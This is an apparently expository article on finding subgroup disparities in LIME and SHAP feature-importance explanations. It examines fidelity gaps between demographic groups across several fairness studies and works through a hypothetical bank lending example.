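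Checking every possible rule is impractical. The Folktables dataset has 16 sensitive features. Even if each were a yes/no attribute that a rule could require, exclude or ignore, there would be 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, combinations. Many would match nobody in the data, but rules with arbitrary coefficients add countless others. Chang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

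The problem becomes easier when a subgroup's importance is a sum of separate numbers for each person, as with LIME weights. Finding the subgroup with the lowest sum is then a form of cost-sensitive classification, which looks for the rule with the lowest total cost. The cost of including a person is that person's LIME weight. Reversing the signs of the weights gives the subgroup with the highest sum.

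### The two-player search

Without limits on size, the search can return useless groups. If every weight is positive, the subgroup with the lowest sum is empty and the one with the highest sum contains everyone. Chang and colleagues therefore set a minimum and a maximum size and treat the search as a game between two players. One chooses the subgroup, and the other sets penalties for breaking the size limits. Each round has three steps:

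1. The subgroup player calculates each person's cost as w_ij − λ_L + λ_U, where λ_L is the penalty for a group that is too small and λ_U the penalty for one that is too large.
2. This player chooses the rule with the lowest total cost.
3. The penalty player raises λ_U if the group exceeds the maximum size, or λ_L if it falls below the minimum.

When the search looks for low sums, a borrower with a weight of −0.02 is worth including at the start. If the group is too large and the penalty λ_U rises to 0.05, including that borrower adds 0.03 to the penalized sum, while including a borrower with a weight of −0.14 still lowers it by 0.09. The penalty therefore removes people with weak effects first, although people with identical sensitive attributes always enter or leave together.

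In step 2, a linear regression predicts costs from the sensitive attributes, and the rule includes everyone with a predicted cost below zero. The theorem behind the algorithm guarantees a mixture of subgroups whose average disparity is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. It assumes that step 2 finds the rule with the lowest total cost, which linear regression doesn't ensure. Because a mixture is also hard to interpret, the researchers take the single subgroups from all the rounds and keep those of a permitted size with the largest disparities. These disparities are large, but they haven't been proven to be the largest possible.

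They ran the search in five size ranges, from 1–5 percent to 20–25 percent of the data. When the candidate groups have similar sizes, a subgroup with an extreme sum also has a nearly extreme average. The search usually converged within 3,000 rounds. It took a few seconds for most features, but about 30 minutes for some features on the larger datasets.

Searching many subgroups will turn up gaps even when the groups don't truly differ. Suppose 1,000 separate groups of 100 people have LIME weights for a feature that all come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Each group's average has a standard error of 0.0124, and the highest of the 1,000 averages will typically exceed the true average by about 0.04. Chang and colleagues guard against this by choosing subgroups on one part of the data and measuring the disparity on a held-out part, which was 20 percent of each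 dataset, or 50 percent for the smallest. For LIME, the disparities and group sizes were very similar in the two parts.

Testing on held-out data reveals a gap that arose only from the choice of subgroup. But the paper's main table shows the largest disparity across all features and size ranges. If that disparity was picked by its held-out value, it is again partly overestimated. The test also uses the same trained model throughout, so it leaves out the error that comes from retraining.

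### What the search found with LIME

The four datasets covered 395 Portuguese school pupils and their mathematics grades, 6,172 American defendants from the COMPAS data, 30,488 bank clients contacted by marketing staff, and 50,008 people in Michigan from the Folktables census data. For COMPAS, the researchers predicted both reoffending within two years and the COMPAS software's risk score. They explained random forests with LIME and found these largest disparities.

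| Dataset and prediction | Feature | Average weight, everyone | Average weight, subgroup | Subgroup's share of the data | Main attributes in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, grade | Past failures | −0.006 | −0.011 | 1% | Alcohol use, urban home |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Age | 0.0009 | −0.14 | 5% | Native American |
| COMPAS, risk score | Age | −0.0003 | −0.06 | 2% | Native American, Black |
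| Bank, sign-up | Number of employees | −0.003 | 0.03 | 3% | Marital status |
| Folktables, income over $50,000 | Age | −0.0007 | −0.11 | 21% | Marital status |

The student result rests on very few people. Half of 395 pupils is about 198, and 1 percent of those is two.

The last column lists the attributes with the largest coefficients, which don't necessarily describe most of the members. The COMPAS data, published by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 6,172 defendants, only 11 of them Native American. A subgroup containing 5 percent of the full data would have about 309 people, of whom at most 11 could be Native American. An appendix by Chang and colleagues describes what appears to be the same subgroup, with the same feature, size and disparity, as young and non-Asian. A reader who took the table's label literally would draw a conclusion about the wrong people. For the COMPAS risk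 score, the text describes minority women who are not Native American, for whom older age helps to explain a lower score.

The bank result has a different complication because the number of employees in this dataset is a quarterly economic indicator, not a fact about the client. A subgroup can have unusual weights for this feature because marketing staff called its members in different quarters from other clients.

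To test whether combining attributes was worthwhile, the researchers repeated the search with subgroups defined by one sensitive attribute. Across all their importance methods, combining attributes found a larger disparity in about half of the cases. In the others, the results were similar, and the single attribute sometimes did slightly better because the search stops once it is within its error tolerance. The clearest advantage of combining attributes came with a gradient method, not LIME. For COMPAS, arrests that led to no charge were about a quarter as important in one combined subgroup as in the whole dataset, and no single-attribute subgroup showed nearly as large a difference.

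Large disparities were also limited to a few features. In LIME explanations of the random forest that predicted reoffending, the largest disparities were 0.144 for age, 0.089 for the number of prior offences and 0.055 for a count of juvenile offences. Every other feature was below 0.025, so an investigator could start with a short list of features.

### Is age 225 times more important?

Chang and colleagues write that age is on average 225 times more important in the Folktables subgroup than in the whole population. The table's figures give a ratio of 157, and allowing for rounding, the ratio could only be between about 140 and 177. More importantly, the ratio divides by the whole-population mean, which is −0.0007. If LIME used its default bins, the signed mean for age across the whole population would be near zero however much the model relies on age.

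The appendix says that the researchers used LIME's standard module for tables, but it doesn't mention binning. Their comparison with logistic regression suggests that binning was on for COMPAS, and probably for Folktables as well. On the COMPAS data, replacing the random forest with logistic regression raised the largest LIME disparity for age from 0.144 to 0.21. Without binning, LIME's other defaults would give almost everyone the same age weight in a logistic regression with 95 features, so this disparity should have been close to zero. All three average age weights in the table are very close to zero, which is also what binning would produce.

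Sampling error alone could reverse the sign of the ratio. The Folktables test set has about 10,000 people. If the standard deviation of their age weights is 0.12, the average would have a standard error of 0.0012, so the true average could easily be +0.0007. The absolute disparity of 0.11 is much more informative. Since the overall average is near zero and the subgroup contains 21 percent of people, the other 79 percent must average about +0.028.

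A difference in age composition could produce the whole disparity. For example, suppose the LIME weights in the four age bins are −0.15, +0.03, +0.06 and +0.06, from youngest to oldest. A subgroup with 80 percent of its members in the youngest bin and 20 percent in the second has an average weight of −0.11, even though the model applies the same rule to everyone. The search is likely to find such a subgroup because it can select people by age, either directly or through marital status. Both are among the sensitive features in Folktables, and people who have never married tend to be young.

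The logistic regression on COMPAS supports this reading. It has a single coefficient for age, so age has the same effect on everyone's log-odds, yet the disparity is larger than for the random forest. A difference in reliance is also unlikely to explain the Folktables result if LIME ran with its defaults, because nearly all of such a difference disappears from LIME's weights when a table has many features. With 52 features and one column that identifies the 21 percent subgroup, a feature with an effect of +1 inside the subgroup and −1 outside it would get LIME weights only about 0.011 apart.

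LIME keeps at most ten features per explanation by default, while these datasets have between 32 and 95. The appendix doesn't specify whether the researchers changed this limit or how they counted missing weights.

They tested the search on artificial data with a known answer, but with SHAP rather than LIME. In a dataset of 4,000 people where the outcome didn't depend on sensitive attributes, the largest disparity was 0.13. They then changed the coefficient of one variable, x₂, from 1 to 50 for older Hispanic people, about 13 percent of the population. The three largest disparities were then for being Hispanic (27.13), age (10.6) and x₂ (1.78). The subgroup for the top feature included 64 percent of the people whose outcomes the researchers had altered.

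The search found roughly the right people, but x₂ was not the top feature. One reason is that x₂ averages 100, so raising its coefficient by 49 also adds about 4,900 to the subgroup's outcomes. SHAP can attribute that shift to the columns that identify the subgroup. Another reason is that the disparity uses signed means, and the SHAP values of people with high and low x₂ have opposite signs, so they largely cancel.

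### Disparities and fairness metrics

Chang and colleagues also checked whether subgroups with large disparities in feature importance differ on standard fairness metrics. For the three LIME results with yes/no outcomes, the table gives each metric's value for the subgroup minus its value for everyone.

| Dataset | AVG-FID | Rate of positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Calibration error |
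|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.14 | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.07 | +0.24 |
| Bank | 0.03 | +0.11 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.15 |
| Folktables | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.19 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly labels positive. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. The differences are substantial, though the bank subgroup's calibration error is lower than average.

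Part of this link is close to automatic. A group whose ages lower the model's output will have negative age weights and fewer positive predictions. In all seven cases the researchers tabulated, including those for SHAP and the gradient method, the subgroup's average importance and its rate of positive predictions differed from the overall figures in the same direction. The researchers don't report the same metrics for subgroups of equal size with small disparities, so the table can't establish how well a large FID predicts unfairness.

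They also used software by Kearns and colleagues to find the subgroups with the most unusual false positive rates, then measured the LIME disparities in them. The largest were 0.04 for COMPAS, 0.008 for Bank and 0.05 for Folktables, all smaller than in the direct search for disparities, as expected. An auditor who looks only for unequal error rates could therefore miss the subgroups with the largest importance gaps, and vice versa.

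The researchers say that trying to derive a general verdict on fairness from FID "would likely be a fool's errand", partly because common definitions of fairness conflict. They accept that feature importance methods can be unstable and often disagree, so none is definitive. Their approach also needs someone to decide in advance which features are sensitive.

### Searching for differences that composition doesn't explain

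A search can penalise composition differences directly. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, look for regions of the data where two populations, such as women and men, have different outcomes despite similar characteristics. Their algorithm chooses the subgroup s that maximises

G(s) × E(s) − λ × C(s)

E is the difference between the two populations' outcomes within the subgroup. G grows with the shares of both populations that the subgroup covers. In its basic form, G is the geometric mean of those shares, so a subgroup that covers 40 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men has a G of 0.20. C measures how much the outcome still depends on other features within the subgroup, and λ sets the penalty for that dependence.

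In a heart-disease dataset, men had much higher rates of disease than women overall. The gap was wider between the ages of 45 and 55 and narrower between 56 and 62. A search for subgroups with small differences found that younger men and women with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate had similar rates of disease.

Xu and Vreeken apply their method to outcomes and prediction errors, but the bank could use a LIME weight as the outcome. In the example with one rule for debt, a subgroup that spans all four debt bins shows a gap between women and men, but the weights inside it depend strongly on debt, so C is large. Within a single bin, the weights don't depend on debt and there is no gap. Xu and Vreeken prove more generally that if group membership affects the outcome only through the other features, no subgroup can have both a difference between the populations and a C of zero.

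This addresses composition but not LIME's tendency to hide differences in reliance. To detect those differences, the bank could keep Chang and colleagues' search algorithm, which works with any score calculated for each person, but replace the LIME weight for debt. The new score would be the change in a borrower's predicted risk when debt rises from a fixed low value to a fixed high one and everything else stays the same. In the example of opposite effects, it would be +0.20 for every woman and −0.20 for every man, so a search over sensitive attributes could find the split immediately. Each score requires only two model queries.

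## Whether explanations are equally faithful for every group

A gap between women's and men's average LIME weights can be statistically significant and still come from LIME instead of the bank's model. This happens if LIME describes the model less accurately for one group, because the extra error doesn't cancel when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. Since 2022, several studies have checked how well explanations match the model in each group. Some found almost no difference, and others found gaps of more than 20 percentage points. Most of these checks compare outputs, but the bank compares weights. LIME's surrogate models can match the bank model's outputs equally well in both groups while their weights hide a real difference.

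### Measuring a fidelity gap

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures. Both compare the LIME surrogate's output for each person's own row with the black-box model's output, then average the results within each group. Fidelity can be measured by accuracy (how often the two outputs fall on the same side of 0.5), AUC, or mean error (the surrogate's output minus the model's, keeping the sign). Let F be the fidelity for everyone and F_j the fidelity for group j.

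- Maximum gap from the average: the largest value of F − F_j over all groups. How far does the overall figure overstate fidelity for the worst-served group?
- Mean gap among subgroups: the average of |F_j − F_k| over all pairs of groups. How much does fidelity typically differ between two groups?

Suppose LIME agrees with the bank's model for 95 percent of 800 men and 85 percent of 200 women. Overall fidelity is 93 percent, so the maximum gap from the average, which is how far the worst group falls below overall fidelity, is 8 points. The mean gap between groups is 10 points. If the percentages for men and women were swapped, overall fidelity would be 87 percent and the maximum gap would be only 2 points, although the mean gap would still be 10. The maximum gap is smaller when the group with lower fidelity is large, because that group pulls the average closer to its own figure.

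### When surrogates preserve the gap in predictions

An auditor who sees only explanations might use the surrogates to judge whether a model predicts higher risks for women than for men. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the demographic parity gap. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) proposed that the surrogates should show nearly the same gap as the model.

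Balagopalan and colleagues proved when this holds. Write each surrogate output as the model's output plus an error, average within each group, and subtract:

gap in surrogates' outputs = gap in model's outputs + (mean error for women − mean error for men)

If the model predicts an average risk of 0.25 for women and 0.20 for men, its gap is 0.05. If the surrogates are on average 0.03 too low for women and correct for men, the auditor sees a gap of only 0.02. The theorem follows from simple arithmetic, so it holds for any surrogate.

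It concerns errors with their signs, which can cancel within a group. Return to the example of opposite effects, in which debt in the highest quarter raises a woman's risk by 0.20 and lowers a man's by 0.20. Let everyone else have a risk of 0.30. With equal groups, equal debts and a wide kernel, LIME gives debt a weight of zero for all of them, and its surrogates return these outputs:

| Borrower | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Error |
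|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, highest debt quarter | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Woman, lower debt | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Man, highest debt quarter | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| Man, lower debt | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

A quarter of each group has high debt, so the mean error is zero for both women and men, and the surrogates preserve the demographic parity gap exactly. The average size of the error is also 0.075 in both groups. An auditor would find no fidelity gap by either measure, yet the weights do not show a difference of 0.40 in how the model responds to debt.

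Fidelity can also differ between groups when the model and the explanations treat them the same. In the bank's linear model, the top income bin has an average of 64,000. Suppose the women in this bin earn 50,000 on average and the men 70,000. The surrogate treats everyone in the bin as earning 64,000, so its output is on average 0.028 too low for the women and 0.012 too high for the men. But everyone in the bin gets the same income weight of −0.08, and the model applies one income coefficient to them all. The gap in mean error is a composition difference, which arises because the women and men in the bin have different incomes.

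### An audit of four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four datasets. The Adult data covers the incomes of 48,842 Americans, with sex as the protected attribute. The law school data (LSAC) records whether 20,427 students passed the bar exam, with five racial groups. The intensive-care data (MIMIC) covers deaths among 21,139 patients, grouped by sex. The fourth dataset covers reoffending among 6,150 defendants, grouped by race. None of the models received the protected attribute. The researchers used LIME to explain the predictions for a held-out tenth of each dataset, with 5,000 perturbed rows per person. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

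| Dataset | Model | Maximum gap from average (accuracy) | Mean gap among groups (accuracy) | Mean gap among groups (mean error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Adult | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| LSAC | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LSAC | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| MIMIC | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
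| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The gaps in accuracy between groups were larger for the neural network on all four datasets, as one would expect of linear surrogates. They also tended to grow when the explanations used fewer features. Dropping a feature from a surrogate removes that feature's contribution, which lowers its accuracy most in groups where the contribution varies most.

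The Adult network has the widest mean accuracy gap among groups (20.6 points) but a gap in mean error of only 0.8. By the theorem, its surrogates would reproduce the demographic parity gap almost perfectly. Much of the accuracy gap could also arise without the surrogates failing one sex in particular. The network's rates of high-income predictions differ by 16 points between women and men, so a useless surrogate that predicted a low income for everybody would agree with the network 16 points more often for one sex than the other. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, differed by 3.0 points.

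The two accuracy gaps can also be used to work out which sex LIME served worse. With two groups, the maximum gap divided by the mean gap equals the better-served group's share of the data. For Adult, 6.9/20.6 is about one third. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so LIME served them better than men, the majority. The researchers also fitted single surrogates to whole models, and the minority had the lowest fidelity in only six of 16 such combinations.

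The LSAC result of 21.4 points is less reliable than the Adult one. About 95 percent of the students passed, so the researchers balanced passes and failures in the training data. Without balancing, the network's mean gap among racial groups was 2.9 points instead of 12.2, and the logistic regression's was 4.6 instead of 1.5. The test set contains about 2,040 students, so a group that makes up 2 percent has about 41 members. If fidelity in that group is around 75 percent, its standard error is nearly 7 points, and taking the maximum over five groups tends to select groups with large errors.

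The paper's margins of error probably leave out the error that comes from sampling the test set. They are based on five replications, but the accuracy of the logistic regression on Adult hardly changed between them (its standard deviation rounds to 0.0). Drawing a new test set of about 4,900 people each time would have moved the accuracy by roughly half a point, so the replications seem to share one test set. It is also unclear how LIME generated the perturbed rows. The researchers report default settings but describe the rows as normal noise around the person's own values, whereas the library sorts numeric values into bins by default. Using bins might change the size of the gaps.

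### Disparities in six explanation methods

At about the same time, Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on German credit data, Portuguese school grades and the COMPAS data on defendants. They tested LIME, SHAP, MAPLE, which like LIME fits local linear models, and three methods based on the model's gradients. For each dataset, they explained a logistic regression and a neural network and compared the results for women and men, or for racial groups in COMPAS.

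The researchers used five measures. Two are the fidelity measures described earlier, applied to the top five features: the overlap with a logistic regression's coefficients, and the prediction gap when noise is added to the other features. Stability is how much an explanation changes after small changes to the row, and consistency is how much it changes between repeated runs. Sparsity is the number of features with a weight above 0.01. The researchers report that 18.5 percent of the 162 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, with 11.1 percent for LIME and 29.6 percent for SHAP. The next table gives the number of p-values below 0.05 printed in the paper, which for SHAP is one more than those percentages imply.

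| Measure | All six methods | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with coefficients | 2 of 18 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Prediction gap | 11 of 36 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sparsity | 12 of 36 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Stability | 5 of 36 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Consistency | 1 of 36 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

All three of LIME's significant results are for logistic regressions, and only one is about fidelity. The consistency result matters little in practice, because repeated runs hardly differed for either sex.

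The design limits how strong any of this evidence can be. The researchers split each dataset at random five times, computed one average per group for each split, and compared the two sets of five averages with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only their order. There are 252 ways to divide ten values into two sets of five, so even if every average for women exceeds every average for men, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This design therefore can't produce a p-value low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction, which requires less than 0.0003 for 162 tests, or 0.0019 for LIME's 27 tests alone.

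No single result therefore remains significant after a strict correction, but there are still more significant results than chance would produce. With five values per group, the highest attainable p-value below 0.05 is 0.032, so if the groups never differed, about five of the 162 tests would be significant, including about one of LIME's 27. But the tests are far from independent, because they all use the same five splits and some methods give nearly identical explanations. The splits also reuse the same people, so a small p-value shows that a disparity recurs across splits of one dataset, which is weaker evidence than finding it in new data.

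Another problem with the prediction gap is that it can differ between groups even when the feature rankings are equally correct. For a logistic regression, a plain gradient ranks the features in the same order as the coefficients, so its ranking is correct for every person. Yet on German credit data, the prediction gap for this method differed significantly by sex (p = 0.032). A likely cause is the logistic curve, on which the same small change in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 nearly three times as much as a probability of 0.1. A group with more predictions near 0.5 then has a larger prediction gap whatever the explanation. LIME's only significant fidelity result comes from the same model, measure and dataset, and has the same p-value.

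A difference in sparsity between groups does not necessarily indicate a fault. Dai and colleagues point out that the model itself may use more features for one group than for another.

### Why SHAP has no gap in one study and many in the other

In the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues, every fidelity gap for SHAP was zero. A row's SHAP values plus the model's average output exactly equal the model's output for that row, so comparing outputs can't reveal an error for either women or men. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations reproduced the model's outputs to within 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, while LIME's local R² had a median of 0.545.

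Individual SHAP values can be wrong and still add up to the correct total, so this perfect score doesn't establish that they are right. The prediction gap depends on which features SHAP ranks highest, and stability depends on how the values change from row to row. Both can differ between groups even when the totals are exact, so the two studies don't contradict each other. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to a subset of the features, the totals no longer matched and gaps between groups appeared there too.

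A zero fidelity gap gives the bank no reason to prefer SHAP for comparing groups, because the way SHAP constructs its values makes the gap zero for any model.

### Where the gaps come from

Neither of the 2022 studies established what causes the gaps. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, investigated this with simulated data, controlling how two groups differed. Each dataset had 20,000 people, a group label and two features, L and C. The outcome had a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, usually depending on whether a weighted sum of the features exceeded a threshold. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with and without the group label, then ran LIME without binning the features, using 1,000 perturbed rows per person. They report the mean accuracy gap between the groups.

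The largest gaps appeared under concept shift, where a feature's relation to the outcome differs by group. L's coefficient in the weighted sum is always +0.5 for the advantaged group. For the disadvantaged group, it is +0.5 under what the paper calls low concept shift, −0.5 under moderate shift and −1.5 under high shift. Going from moderate to high shift raised the fidelity gap from 1.5 to 5.9 points for neural networks that received the group label, and from 3.7 to 27.6 points for those that did not.

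Removing the group label made the gap larger, probably because L and C still reveal most people's group in this simulation. The network can still learn two different rules, but only as a curved function of L and C, which a linear surrogate fits badly. Logistic regressions had gaps of less than 1 point under the same conditions. Without an interaction term, they can't learn that the effect reverses, so LIME can approximate them easily. A small fidelity gap can therefore mean that the model has missed a real difference between the groups.

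The other causes had weaker effects. Under covariate shift, the training data for the disadvantaged group covers only part of the range in the test data. When the overlap was 20 percent, the gap reached about 4.5 points for networks with the group label and 0.8 points for those without. With full overlap, the gap was 0.2 points for both. When C strongly affected the outcome, leaving it out produced a gap of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.1 when the network received C.

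Small samples also produced gaps of at most about 1.6 points. For networks without the group label, the gap stayed at 0.19 whether the disadvantaged group made up 5 percent of the training data or 50 percent. Being small did not by itself make a group's explanations poor, but both groups followed the same rule in this experiment, so LIME lost little by mixing them. Size matters much more when the rules differ. Dai and colleagues' 2021 paper gives an example in which a model predicts yes for one group when a feature exceeds 6 and for the other when it exceeds 5. With groups of equal size, a single linear boundary falls at about 5.5 and is wrong for both. When the group with the cut-off of 6 made up 27 percent of the population, they found that LIME's boundary lay close to the majority's 5.

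If that boundary falls at the weighted average, 5.27, and the feature is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10 in both groups, the surrogate misclassifies 7.3 percent of the minority and 2.7 percent of the majority. A surrogate that includes group membership as a separate term can reduce this error by shifting the boundary for one group, but it still can't represent an effect that reverses between groups.

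These results fit Popoola and Sheppard's 2026 review of explanation fairness, which lists "surrogate mismatch" as a cause of unfairness. Linear approximations are less accurate for a group whose members lie in sparse regions of the data or where the model's function curves sharply. Concept shift creates such curvature, which seems to have mattered far more than small group size in the simulations.

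LIME's explanations are least trustworthy when the model responds differently to women and men, which is the difference the bank's analyst is looking for. LIME tends to be about equally faithful for both groups when the model applies nearly the same simple rule to them, but then there is little difference to find. A fidelity gap could be a useful warning that the model's behaviour differs between groups, but it is not a reliable one, since the opposite effects of debt produced no gap.

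### The Adult data again

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated their experiments on the Adult dataset. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately. The neural network with sex as an input, for example, was 78 percent accurate for men and 91 percent for women. To test for concept shift, they checked whether the relation between working hours and income differs by sex, and found an interaction significant at the 10 percent level. With 48,842 people in the dataset, even a slight difference could be statistically significant at that level.

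They trained the models on equal numbers of women and men. The fidelity gaps between the sexes were:

| Model | Sex included | Sex left out |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Neural network | 7.8 | 6.7 |

Leaving out sex reduced the gap here but greatly increased it in the simulation with high concept shift. Covariate shift also had inconsistent effects. As the men's training data came to cover the full range of working hours, the gap fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points for one version of the neural network but rose from 0.5 to 2.9 for the other. The researchers expected leaving out nationality to widen the gap, but for the network it narrowed from 8.3 to 7.0 points. The simulations identify conditions that can produce large gaps, but they do not predict the gaps in real data well.

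Mhasawade and colleagues also found that LIME's fidelity differs between women and men on Adult, but their gaps differ in size from those in the 2022 audit. For neural networks without sex as an input, they found a gap of 6.7 points, while the audit found 20.6. For logistic regressions, their gap was the larger one, at 4.6 points against 2.4. The studies used different networks, training samples and numbers of perturbed rows. A published fidelity gap for a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the gap the bank would find with its own model and settings.

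Researchers have since asked the same question about language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) examines gender disparities using measures such as how strongly an explanation concentrates on a few words. The explanations it studies assign importance to words in a text, so its results don't carry over directly to LIME weights for tabular features.

### Changing LIME to narrow the gap

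One remedy adds a fairness term to LIME's objective. The version that Dai and colleagues proposed in 2021 solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + λ₁Ω(g) + λ₂ψ(f, g) ]

where ψ is the absolute difference between the demographic parity gaps of the black-box model and the surrogate, measured on the perturbed rows. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much simplicity and fairness count. In a trial with a neural network on the COMPAS data, the researchers compared the average mismatch ψ with that of ordinary LIME and called the results promising. They presented the method as a "provocation" and not as a finished proposal.

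The theorem about mean errors shows that this penalty term is a weak constraint. If a least-squares surrogate includes an intercept and a term for sex, its kernel-weighted mean error is zero among both the perturbed women and the perturbed men. So if ψ compares probabilities using those weights, it is zero even without the penalty (LIME's small ridge penalty hardly changes this). The penalty can matter when the surrogate leaves out sex or when ψ compares yes/no predictions. But a surrogate can incur no penalty and still give debt a weight of zero when debt has opposite effects for women and men.

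Balagopalan and colleagues tried a method called Just Train Twice, which doesn't need to know anyone's group:

1. Fit the surrogate as usual.
2. Find the perturbed rows for which the surrogate and the model give different yes/no predictions.
3. Multiply the kernel weights of those rows by a constant and fit the surrogate again.

The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. With neural networks, the method reduced the AUC gaps on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on Adult was significant, and only at the 10 percent level. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. There was little to improve for logistic regressions.

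The second fit also changes what a LIME weight measures. Just Train Twice counts perturbed rows several times if the first surrogate got them wrong, so the average outputs inside and outside the row's bin no longer describe the same mix of borrowers. If the first surrogate gets different rows wrong for women than for men, the mix also differs between the groups. The bank could then narrow the gap in fidelity between women and men but create a difference in their LIME weights.

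Other attempts change the data or the black-box model. Training the models on equal numbers of women and men reduced LIME's accuracy gap for the Adult network only from 20.6 to 19.1 points. Removing information about the protected group worked better, at least for single surrogates of the whole model. On the intensive-care data, Balagopalan and colleagues kept ten features that carried almost no information about sex, and the accuracy gaps fell to 0.6 points or less. A bank could rarely do this, because many of the features it needs to predict default also differ between women and men.

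Talukdar and colleagues trained a language model to detect hate speech while suppressing demographic information and relying on the words that human annotators had marked. Of the three models they compared, this one had the smallest difference between demographic groups in how well its explanations matched the annotators' choices. Agreement with annotators is a measure of plausibility, so this result does not necessarily mean that the explanations were more equally faithful across groups.

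### Checking the weights in each group

The bank can test its sixth premise by comparing weights instead of outputs. For each borrower, the analyst draws 20 incomes from the borrower's own bin and 20 from the other bins, using LIME's distributions, and keeps the rest of the row fixed. The direct effect of the borrower's income bin is the model's average output for the first 20 incomes minus its average for the other 20. The error in the LIME weight is the weight minus this effect. Testing 200 women and 200 men takes 16,000 model queries, about as many as LIME uses to explain three borrowers. The difference between the groups' mean errors is the part of the gap in mean weights that comes from LIME.

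The earlier example of a 10 percent minority, in which high debt has opposite effects in the two groups, shows why the errors need their signs and why the analyst should compare them within bins:

| Borrower with high debt | LIME weight | Direct effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | −0.157 | +0.20 | −0.357 |
| Majority | −0.163 | −0.20 | +0.037 |

LIME's error is nearly ten times as large for the minority member. The two LIME weights differ by only 0.006, while the direct effects differ by 0.40. Once the analyst has computed the direct effects, they can answer the bank's question better by comparing those effects between groups than by correcting the LIME weights.

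## Using group comparisons in decisions

The bank's analyst has found a gap of 0.04 between women's and men's average income weights. A comparison of LIME averages like this one can supply leads worth investigating. It isn't enough to justify changing the model, because a change has to improve the bank's decisions. It also isn't enough to give a refused applicant as a reason, because the reason has to be true of that applicant.

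### What each use requires

Checking a false lead takes a few hours, so even weak evidence can justify following one up. Even a composition difference may be worth investigating. If women have lower recorded incomes, for example, an investigator might discover that the application form leaves out part-time earnings. Missing a lead is the greater danger. Default LIME can hide nearly all of an effect that reverses between the groups, so finding no gap is not a reason to close an investigation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against LIME when users need consistent explanations of a model's overall predictions rather than of single cases, partly because the results depend on how LIME samples.

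To justify a change, the bank needs to know how the change affects the errors in each group. LIME can't measure this because it doesn't use the recorded defaults. The bank has to train the changed model and compare it with the old one on borrowers who weren't in either model's training data. A LIME gap can at most suggest which change to try first.

A group comparison is no use for giving someone reasons for a decision. A woman who is refused a loan can't correct or contest an average over other women. A LIME explanation of her own row is about her, but it may compare her with the wrong people. Suppose the bank's model is linear and lowers predicted risk by 0.002 for each extra 1,000 of income. Her predicted risk is 0.18, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.15. LIME gives her income of 42,000 a weight of −0.08, which suggests that her income helped her. But if she earned 60,000, the average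 among accepted applicants, her risk would be 0.18 − 0.002 × 18 = 0.144, and the bank would accept her. Her income is therefore a reason for the refusal. LIME's weight is also correct, but it compares her income bin with the three lower ones, while a refused applicant needs a comparison with the people the bank accepts.

### Following up a lead in the COMPAS data

Chang and colleagues investigated a subgroup difference in their random forest for predicting reoffending, then changed the model. They found the difference with SHAP, not LIME. The number of prior offences had a much higher average SHAP value in a subgroup defined largely by being a Native American or African American man. This subgroup made up about 9 percent of the training data. The forest was about 1 percent less accurate for the subgroup than overall, and its false positive rate was about 1 percent higher.

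The researchers tried two remedies. Training a separate model for the subgroup cut its false positive rate by 7.5 percent, raised its accuracy by 7 percent, and more than halved the gap in average SHAP values for prior offences. Removing prior offences from the original model moderately reduced the disparity in the fairness metrics but noticeably worsened the model's performance.

The separate model's gains are based on few people. If Chang and colleagues tested it on the held-out fifth of the 6,172 defendants, the subgroup had about 111 members there. The standard error of an accuracy near 70 percent is then about 4 points, so the initial difference of 1 percent could easily be chance, and the later gain of 7 percent is about eight more correct predictions. Training separate models for other subgroups of the same size would be a useful control. If those models gained as much, the SHAP disparity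 would explain little of the improvement.

The smaller SHAP gap is also weak evidence. For a roughly linear model, a feature's SHAP values average about zero over the people used as the reference. If a separate model used the subgroup as its own reference, the gap would therefore shrink even if that model responded to prior offences exactly as the old one did.

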